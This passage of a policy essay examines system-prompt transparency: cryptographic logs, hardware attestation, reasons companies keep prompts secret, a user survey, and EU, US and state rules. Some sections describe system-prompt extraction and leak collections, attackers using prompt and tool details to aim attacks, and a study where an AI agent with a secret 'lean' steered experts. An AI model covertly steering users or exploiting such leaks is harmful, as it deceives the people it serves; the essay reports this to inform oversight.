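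where H is a function that turns any text into a short code and gives a completely different code if a single letter changes. Anyone who saved yesterday's fingerprint can tell whether the company has since altered or removed an older entry, because the later fingerprints would no longer fit.

A log like this would show whether a company had quietly replaced an old prompt or backdated an entry, but not whether the product runs on the logged text. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records for individual API replies, which would tie each request to its response and reveal whether a service in between had changed either without permission. A developer could add the fingerprint of the current prompt to each record. Users would still have to trust the developer's statement, but if it were false, they would have a signed copy to show a court or a journalist.

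Hardware attestation goes further because the evidence comes from the chip instead of the company's staff. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how it works. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's operator can't read or modify. The hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the exact software loaded into the enclave and signs a statement containing it. A user's device can check the signature against the chip maker's key and the measurement against a public list.

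If an enclave's signed statement only identifies what is running there, a company could run an approved model in the enclave for show while a different one answers the public, as *Trust, but verify* (2025) objects. To prevent this, the enclave can add to the statement the key for its own encrypted connection and a fresh random number, which shows that the statement isn't an old one. The user's device can then confirm that it is talking to that enclave and not to another machine. The alternative is a mathematical proof that the model calculated a reply correctly, but *Trust, but verify* cites 13 minutes to produce one for a single run of a fairly small model.

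Apple already combines a public log with attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it promised to publish the software for every version it puts into service and record each version in an append-only log. According to the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running software on the public list. Apple also says in *Private Cloud Compute* that its engineers have no special access, even during an outage, and that no additional software can be loaded while a server is running. Outside researchers can run the server software on their own computers. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that this copy has minor changes to its startup process and the core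 of its operating system.

This is a stronger arrangement than automatic publication, because if an employee bypassed the log, phones would not connect to the affected servers. It also helps prevent one person from being given a different version from everyone else, which is a stated aim of Apple's design. However, the user's software has to perform the check, and users still have to trust Apple, which makes both the phones and the servers.

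Apple built the system to protect users' privacy. A chatbot company that wanted to prove which prompt it was using would also have to decide whether to include the prompt in the software that the hardware measures. If it did, changing a single word would produce a new measurement and require a new entry in the log. If the software instead fetched the prompt from a database after starting, the measurement would stay the same through every edit. The company could deal with that by having the enclave include the prompt's fingerprint in its signed statement, since the hardware lets the enclave add data to the statement.

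*The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. A fully attested Grok could still have run with the "politically incorrect" prompt line that xAI published in July 2025.

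## What are the reasons for keeping prompts private, and what do users want?

Signed logs and attested hardware only help if a company is willing to show its prompt, and most aren't. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can serve legitimate purposes, such as protecting proprietary methods and keeping people from finding and getting around safety measures. Companies may also worry about dangerous details in the text, hostile readings of single lines, and publishing far more than anyone will read.

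### Help for attackers

A published prompt gives attackers the exact wording of every rule in it, and a public diff shows them each new rule on the day it takes effect. According to the security company Akamai, attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tools and safeguards before they attack. Akamai has an interest in this claim because it sells a product meant to catch attackers at that stage, but the claim is plausible, and a published prompt would give attackers some of the information they look for.

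The usual reply comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily limit on customer transfers. Knowing the limit may help somebody get past it if only the chatbot enforces it, but is harmless if the bank's payment software does. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the product and watching how it responds.

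OWASP (2026) renamed this risk "Hidden Context Exposure" in the current edition, released on August 3, and ranked it eighth of ten. The category now covers everything the model reads that the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. OWASP advises assuming "that hidden context is discoverable", as quoted in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review of the list by the security company Invicti.

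That advice is about building a product safely, and publishing the prompt can still carry risk. OWASP now describes exposure as an amplifier because it makes other attacks easier to aim. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide for developers, rates the possible damage from "informational", when the text contains no secrets or security logic, to "critical", when it contains passwords or when the application relies on its secrecy to decide who may do what. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker obtains no password but learns the names of the model's tools and what input each one takes, which provides specific targets for later attempts. The security case for withholding tool descriptions is therefore stronger than the case for withholding instructions about tone.

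When Anthropic opened its archive in August 2024, several specialists told the trade publication ITPro that publishing the prompts added little danger (*Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*). Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro said that knowing the prompt might help with some kinds of attack, but that many others don't depend on it. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs expected attackers to get hold of prompts anyway, so he thought publication mainly helps ordinary users. These were opinions rather than measurements, and AI assistants now have more tools that an attacker could misuse. I still expect the specialists to be right about a consumer chatbot whose main protections against dangerous requests are in its training and classifiers.

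### Prompts that leak anyway

Attackers can often get a system prompt even if the company hasn't published it. In July 2025 Neumann and colleagues looked up GitHub's most popular collections of system prompts, many of them extracted from closed products. The top one had 65,900 stars (bookmarks users give to projects they like), and four others had between 7,300 and 11,500. One of those four was trending on GitHub in September 2026, according to Four Signals' *[GitHub Trending] asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* (2026). Breunig got the copy of Fable 5.1's prompt that he analyzed that month from the same collection, although Anthropic publishes a version itself.

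Publishing part of a prompt doesn't stop leaks. About a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, an X user posted what was supposedly its full prompt, at roughly 120,000 characters (Pliny the Liberator, in *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*). That is around 20,000 words, compared with several thousand in the prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5.1. If the leak is genuine, collectors of leaked prompts had several times as much text as the official archive offers.

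Leaked prompts are more useful to attackers than to journalists and researchers. An attacker can work from a rough copy and test whether the attack succeeds. Anyone accusing a company of slanting its product needs to prove the prompt's exact wording and the date it went live, and a leak is rarely enough to prove either. Secrecy may therefore hinder journalists and researchers more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

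### Copying by rivals

A company can spend weeks testing a prompt that a competitor could copy in seconds. This matters most to small firms that rent a model from a larger one, because their competitors can rent the same model, and the prompt and tools may be most of what distinguishes their products. Akamai calls prompts "secret sauce" and says they often contain crucial business logic. Of the 1,309 prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected, 1,107 were for single-purpose assistants, such as a German teacher for beginners, and these averaged about 2,800 characters, or roughly a page. The maker of a product like that has much more to lose from publication than Anthropic does, since a competitor can't reproduce Claude by copying its prompt.

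The argument is weaker for large developers. Their competitors can read leaked prompts too, and a prompt written to correct one model's flaws may do little for another model. Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts for more than two years, so the commercial harm is evidently tolerable. It withholds its coding prompts, but OpenAI publishes its own, so the two companies seem to disagree about which prompts should stay private.

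A company that hides its prompt from competitors also hides it from customers. Willison (2025) argues that a company that conceals its prompt and tool descriptions withholds "the most useful documentation" of its service from its most sophisticated users. Someone who relies on an assistant for research would like to know when it searches the web and when it answers from memory, and the instructions for its search tool may be the only written explanation.

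### Sensitive lists and redaction

Some text shouldn't be public. AI Futures Project, which otherwise wants prompts and model specifications published, imagines a company that tells its model never to mention certain obscure bomb-making techniques. To do that precisely, the company might have to list the techniques, and publishing that list would help anyone who wanted to build a bomb.

AI Futures Project proposes that the company redact the list, say what kind of material it removed and why, and give readers a reason to believe it. In the group's example, an outside body of bomb experts reads the passage and confirms that it contains nothing else that should alarm the public. The group doesn't think this is foolproof, but it argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It also points to Anthropic's tests for nuclear risks, which it considers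 even more secure because the nuclear scientists did not tell the company what they were testing for.

The proposal works better for a list that rarely changes than for a prompt that staff may edit at any time. An expert who approved the hidden passage in March has not approved later edits, and readers can't see whether there have been any. The company could fix this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden passage with each release, so that readers could detect any change without seeing the text. It would need to add some random characters first, because otherwise people could work out a short passage by testing guesses against the fingerprint. An emergency edit could go live at once, marked as unreviewed until the expert had read it.

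Companies would also be tempted to redact material that is merely embarrassing. Publishing the length of each hidden passage would help, since readers would ask why a list of dangerous techniques had suddenly grown by 300 words. Many such lists don't need to be in a prompt. OWASP recommends keeping sensitive data out of prompts and detecting harmful content with separate systems, which would move the list to a classifier, where the same expert could check it.

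### Lines taken out of context

Critics can single out one sentence from a prompt that contains thousands of words of compromises. In July 2025, much of the blame for Grok's antisemitic posts fell on a published line about politically incorrect claims, but xAI said unpublished instructions had caused them. Other companies could reasonably have concluded that publishing prompts invites blame for the wrong thing. Publishing also hurts users if staff start deleting useful instructions because they would look bad in a headline. Grok's line about the word "teenage" may have been such an instruction.

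But keeping prompts secret doesn't protect a company from this, and a hidden line looks worse when it comes out. Sometimes that bad impression is deserved. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the chatbot had an instruction not to bring up privacy complaints. It is hard to think of surrounding text that would make that instruction sound much better.

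Hidden instructions also appear to be effective at swaying people. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which human experts worked with an AI agent that had a secret "lean" toward one option. The experts went along with it 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lasser notes that the task was low-stakes and fairly neutral in values, and suspects that people are harder to sway on things they care about. Even so, if experts mostly follow a lean they don't know about, ordinary users are unlikely to spot a slanted instruction from the answers alone. Letting them read the instructions seems worthwhile, even if it leads to some unfair headlines.

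### Does publication push instructions out of sight?

The more a line in a published prompt can hurt a company, the more reason the company has to put later instructions outside the published prompt. If that happens often, published prompts could become blander and more reassuring while the products stay the same.

Some sensitive instructions have appeared outside the published prompt, such as Anthropic's rule against admitting copyright infringement and its hidden limits on help with AI development. Neither case shows that Anthropic put them there because it publishes the prompt. The copyright rule is about quoting search results, so it belongs with the search tool, and Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limits. Companies that don't publish their prompts also put instructions in more than one place, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's API.

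A sensitive instruction that moved from a published prompt to an unpublished one would be better evidence of concealment. The closest example is Claude's rules for ending abusive chats. They were in the published prompt for Fable 5 but, according to the model's own output, are in an unpublished block for Fable 5.1. Those rules are not very sensitive, so the motive was more likely tidying up than concealment.

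Other sensitive instructions became public or stayed public. Claude's ban on lyrics seems to have moved from unpublished text into the published prompt, and Anthropic published the passage on US export controls that Willison (2026) quotes. Even xAI publicly restored a version of Grok's "politically incorrect" line after deleting it.

So publication has not led these two companies to hide everything awkward, but it may have led them to hide some things, and outsiders would mostly not know. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by stating, for each version, how many words the model receives in a typical chat and how many of them are public. If the public share fell, readers would know which versions to ask about, though the drop wouldn't prove concealment, because new tools need new descriptions.

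### Too much to read?

At 250 words a minute, the leaked Fable 5 prompt would take about 80 minutes to read, and the next version may arrive within months. Publishing that much text could leave people less informed than a good one-page summary would, and it could let a company hide a bad line in the published text. A few determined readers can read it on everyone else's behalf, as they did with Fable 5's long system card, but that doesn't tell us what ordinary users would find useful.

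In a survey published in 2026, Neumann and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English and had used conversational AI through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The final sample of 109 people came from 19 countries, with more than half from Britain and the United States. Participants read an explanation of system prompts with real examples from Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and rated the benefits and risks of various kinds of instruction. They then looked at mock-ups of a chat app that disclosed its prompt at different moments.

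About 68% of respondents wanted to see something of the system prompt, and another 21% said it depended on the situation, for a total of 89%. Those who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, or an unexplained refusal. The most common reasons for wanting transparency were to trust the system and to learn its capabilities and limits. More than half had no personal reason to oppose transparency, and those who did mostly said it would be too much information or impractical.

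Most participants accepted at least one reason for secrecy. When Neumann and colleagues showed them eight general arguments against transparency, 73% accepted security risks as a valid concern, 57% accepted misuse and 40% accepted political weaponization. Legal liability and damage to the company's brand were accepted least often. One participant agreed that transparency could be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine". So many participants wanted some transparency, and so many accepted the security concern, that at least 61% of the sample must have done both.

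The figures on timing and format are easy to misread. Some 55% wanted disclosure when the system is updated, but that is 53 of the 97 people who wanted any transparency, or 49% of the whole sample. The survey's summary also reports that 27% of participants wanted the full prompt and 23% a summary. These are really shares of 333 choices, because each person picked a format for every moment they had selected. What people wanted varied a lot with the moment:

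| When to disclose | People who chose it | Full prompt | Summary of the whole prompt | Notice of an update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First use | 58 | 28% | 33% | 2% |
| System update | 53 | 17% | 15% | 28% |
| In the settings, on demand | 53 | 47% | 15% | 2% |

Users seem to want both an archive where they can look up the full text of a prompt and a changelog that briefly notes each change.

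The survey had only 109 participants, so sampling error alone could shift the 89% by about six points either way and the 55% by about ten. The sample was also unusually interested in AI: 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed. Before the transparency questions, participants had spent a good while thinking about the risks of prompts and had seen examples that included Grok's line about politically incorrect claims. The most important limitation is that nobody had to choose between a public prompt and a slightly safer product, and people who say they want to read a prompt may never open it.

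Neumann and colleagues suggest disclosure in layers, with a brief guide to the prompt's priorities for everyone and the full technical details in the settings. They also propose "prompt cards", short documents that explain what a prompt contains, why, and for whom, which the company would update as the prompt changes. Layered disclosure addresses the worry about overload fairly well, as long as the company also publishes the full text. A company that published only the guide would be choosing which instructions to present as priorities. For example, a guide to WhatsApp's prompt would probably have left out the instruction about privacy complaints.

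## What do laws and purchasing rules require?

In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, most participants wanted to see at least some of the system prompt, but none of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires companies to show it to users. Under the rules that mention prompts, the text goes to officials, and companies would not have to tell anyone about most edits to a live prompt.

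### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chat assistants. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security chapter, which covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. This class normally includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief from the research group GovAI.

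A company that signs the chapter promises to write a Model Report on each such model. Under Measure 7.1, the report must explain how the company intends the model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt.

The company sends the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time the model reaches the market. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report doesn't have to include the Measure 7.1 material, so the AI Office might not receive the prompt until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

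The public gets much less. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary has to describe the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the prompt. Companies with no public prompt therefore aren't breaking the Code, provided the AI Office has the text. The Future of Life Institute quotes Measure 7.1 above its table of published prompts, which could give the opposite impression.

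The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here. OpenAI and Google have therefore promised to show a regulator their chat assistants' prompts, which they don't publish. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The AI Act still applies to companies outside the Code if they offer their models in Europe. According to Chan, the Commission expects these companies to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Such a company could presumably argue that it doesn't need to hand over a prompt.

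### Which prompt?

Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt", as if each model had only one. Chan argues that a company must supply the prompts for all its products that use the model, including the website, the phone apps and the API. These prompts can differ. xAI's prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant told it to take a nonpartisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but the API prompt lacked this instruction. An official who saw only one prompt would misjudge how xAI was guarding against political manipulation. Chan also cites the Code's introduction, where signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model when they assess its risks.

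This reading is sensible, but it comes from one researcher, and the AI Office may not adopt it. Even under this reading, the Code generally wouldn't cover prompts written by other businesses that build on the model, which would leave out most of the single-purpose assistants whose prompts Neumann and colleagues collected.

The Code's definition of a system prompt may also exclude instructions that software inserts partway through a conversation, like the ones behind Codex's goal command. It covers text "provided to a model before a user interaction begins", so a company that read it literally could leave those instructions out of its report.

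However, the AI Office also receives information that no public prompt archive contains. The Model Report must describe every safety measure the company has put in place, which should include classifiers, and the limitations of each. If the AI Office asks, the company must also explain, as far as it knows, how the software components around the model fit together. This information could be more useful than the prompt to somebody trying to find out why an assistant's behavior changed.

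### When the AI Office learns of an edit

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues list further training, new tools and serious incidents as examples. When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish the new report before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". After approving the new report, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

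Few prompt edits would meet this test. Chan suggests that deleting an instruction to refuse questions about weapons of mass destruction could add to systemic risk. An instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner is harder to classify. The Code lists freedom of information and democratic processes among the interests that companies should consider, but a company could easily decide that one slanted sentence didn't undermine its whole safety case.

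A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The new report needs a changelog, but this only has to explain how and why the report itself changed. An edit that went live in February and was removed in April might therefore not appear in either the January or the July report.

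The edits to Grok show that these deadlines are too long for prompts. xAI edited the bot's published prompt on July 9, 12 and 15, 2025, before the Code's commitments took effect. If they had been in effect and xAI had approved an updated report on July 9, it would have had until July 16 to send it. By then, the two later edits would have made the prompt in that report out of date.

Officials might have learned more under the Code's rules on serious incidents. If a model contributes to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the company must send an initial report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyze the root cause, including "the inputs used" to produce the harmful output. Grok's antisemitic posts might have qualified as such an incident, and the inputs that produced them included the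 revived instructions that xAI never published in full.

The AI Office also needs to know whether the prompt it receives is the one in use. Chan argues that the two must match, because the Code defines a system prompt as text the model actually receives. To check, Chan suggests asking the company, comparing the text with leaked prompts, and requesting documents on how the company prevents unauthorized edits. The first two are weak, especially when a company doesn't know its own records are wrong. The third is more promising because it lets officials examine the approval process, which outsiders can't see in a diff. None of the three provides technical proof of what the product is running.

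### What happens if a company breaks the rules

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the Act intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information or answers it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

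Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. It must also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

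In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office has also opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be most useful for catching unreviewed edits, since an employee can see that a submitted prompt is out of date long before an official would think to ask.

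### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government has addressed prompts through its purchasing rules. On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order on buying AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

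Under that exception, a supplier could give its model a political slant and still comply if users could easily find out about it. The order also tells the White House budget office to let suppliers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A supplier could therefore disclose evaluations instead of the prompt.

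One of the order's examples is a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The order attributes this to the model's training, but the AI Futures Project traces it to a line in the prompt. If that is right, an agency that examined only the training would have missed the cause of the best-known case of the problem the order addresses.

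The budget office's guidance followed on December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, divides what agencies should request into two levels. Every supplier of a language model has to provide:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way to report biased answers

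System prompts appear only at the second, "enhanced" level, which an agency may use if it decides it needs more information. At that level it can ask for the instructions on how to answer when evidence is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what kinds of output the filters block, and whether a reseller has added its own prompts or classifiers. The guidance suggests agencies may want this information for models the public will use. Neumann and colleagues mention government mandates for suppliers to disclose their prompts, but this guidance leaves the decision to each agency.

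Under a footnote on later changes, agencies "should similarly consider" asking for updated disclosures when a supplier adds new AI enhancements, features or components. A new search tool would count, but a reworded sentence in the prompt probably wouldn't, even if it changed more answers. An agency that wants to know about prompt edits would need a contract that requires the supplier to report them.

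Agencies that buy through a reseller may struggle to get the prompt. Vought acknowledges that what they can learn depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

A supplier that breaks these terms first gets a chance to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. For a large supplier, losing a federal contract could hurt more than a modest fine. But the prompt goes to the agency, which has no duty to publish it, so the public and the officials who use the assistant every day might not see it.

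The guidance applies to new purchases from the date of the memo, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory policy across the department, covering how staff buy, develop and use AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticized the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The first complaint is fair, but the second is a little too strong because agencies are supposed to add the new terms to an old contract before they extend it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

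### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is closer to a public disclosure law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the report to include the system prompt.

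A prompt edit probably isn't a substantial modification either, because the law defines these models by the computing power used to train them, and an edit involves no training. Retraining that made an assistant flatter its users might count, depending on how much the developer changed.

SB 53 could still apply to some edits indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. If a company's framework promised that two people would approve any change to safety instructions, an edit without both approvals would break the law. When a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. California thus requires a kind of changelog for safety policies, but not for prompts.

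New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't require developers to publish their prompts. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are still federal proposals, so they don't require anyone to disclose a system prompt or report a change to one.

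Suppose a company adds a sentence to its assistant's system prompt, telling the assistant to recommend the company's own products whenever it can. The table shows whom the company would have to tell about the change.

| Rule | Who must the company tell? | When? | Penalty for not telling them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code and AI Act | The AI Office, if an updated report is due | Up to six months later | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
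| US purchasing guidance | A federal agency, if its contract covers prompts and later edits | Whenever the contract specifies | Loss of the contract, plus removal costs |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably nobody | No deadline | None for this edit |

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

In May 2025, days after the "white genocide" incident, the AI Futures Project urged companies to publish their prompts and model specifications, and governments to consider making this mandatory. It included specifications because a company required to publish only its prompts could train a bias into the model instead.

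Besides political slant, the group worries that an assistant could, for example, recommend a particular antidepressant to a sad user because the drug's maker paid for the mention. In the longer term, it fears that a few people could use very capable AI to take control of the economy or the government. It would want to know in advance whether the specification told the AI to obey even unethical orders from the chief executive.

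It also argues that the idea suits governments outside the United States, because a mandate in any large market would make companies transparent everywhere. This is plausible if the mandate requires a public page, which anyone in the world can read. But the EU, a large market, chose to require reports to a regulator, which don't inform readers elsewhere. A company could also write a separate prompt for the country with the mandate and publish only that one.

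The proposal is a short essay that leaves out most of what a law would need, including which products a company must cover, how soon it must publish an edit, and what the penalty would be. The group instead relies on existing law to deter companies from lying. It argues that carmakers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most don't because they fear the consequences. It would also protect and reward whistleblowers, and it expects a company that trained its AI on a secret specification to face at least securities fraud charges.

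The comparison with cars and cookies supports the argument less than it seems to, because ordinary law on false statements is only part of what keeps carmakers and cookie companies honest. They must also meet specific rules about emissions and labels, and officials can test a car or a cookie to check the reported numbers.

### Is an out-of-date prompt page illegal?

In the United States, the main federal law on deceptive statements to consumers is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

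The AI Futures Project is probably right that a company would have a serious problem under this test if it published one prompt as its live text while knowingly running another. The cases that have come up are less clear.

A page that is accurate but incomplete can be deceptive, although saying nothing usually isn't. If a company said its published prompt was used in every conversation, but chats with web search used a different one, a reasonable reader could be misled. The FTC would still have to show that this mattered to people's decisions. A page that states it contains only one version, as Anthropic's has since November 2026, is unlikely to mislead anyone in this way. A company can therefore avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, without publishing any more of its instructions.

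xAI's stale repository is a harder case for the FTC. Its files have dates, so anyone who looks can see how old they are. The company did promise in 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, and the FTC has often treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive. But xAI could answer that it kept the promise for months and never guaranteed that it would continue. It could add that hardly anyone chose Grok because of a page on GitHub. The instructions missing in July 2025 would raise a similar argument about whether xAI had ever presented the repository as complete.

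Even if the FTC won, a first offense might cost the company little. Under its general power over deception, the agency can usually seek civil penalties only after a company violates an existing order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state laws let them or the state's attorney general bring a case.

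Securities fraud law applies even less well to a neglected page. Investors would generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something that mattered to the investment. Forgetting to update a repository isn't knowing or reckless deception, unless executives kept telling investors that it was current.

Whistleblower protection has a related weakness, because it usually covers only employees who reasonably believe that the company has broken a law. If leaving a page out of date is legal, an engineer who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on serious safety risks and who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. An engineer who found a secret instruction to favor one political party might not qualify.

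A publication law could close much of this gap by requiring each company to make a dated statement that the page contains every instruction its product receives, apart from marked redactions. If the page were outdated or incomplete, the statement would be false, and an employee who reported this would be reporting a violation. The law would also need a deadline much shorter than the EU's five business days. One day would be more than enough for a company whose software can publish prompts as it deploys them.
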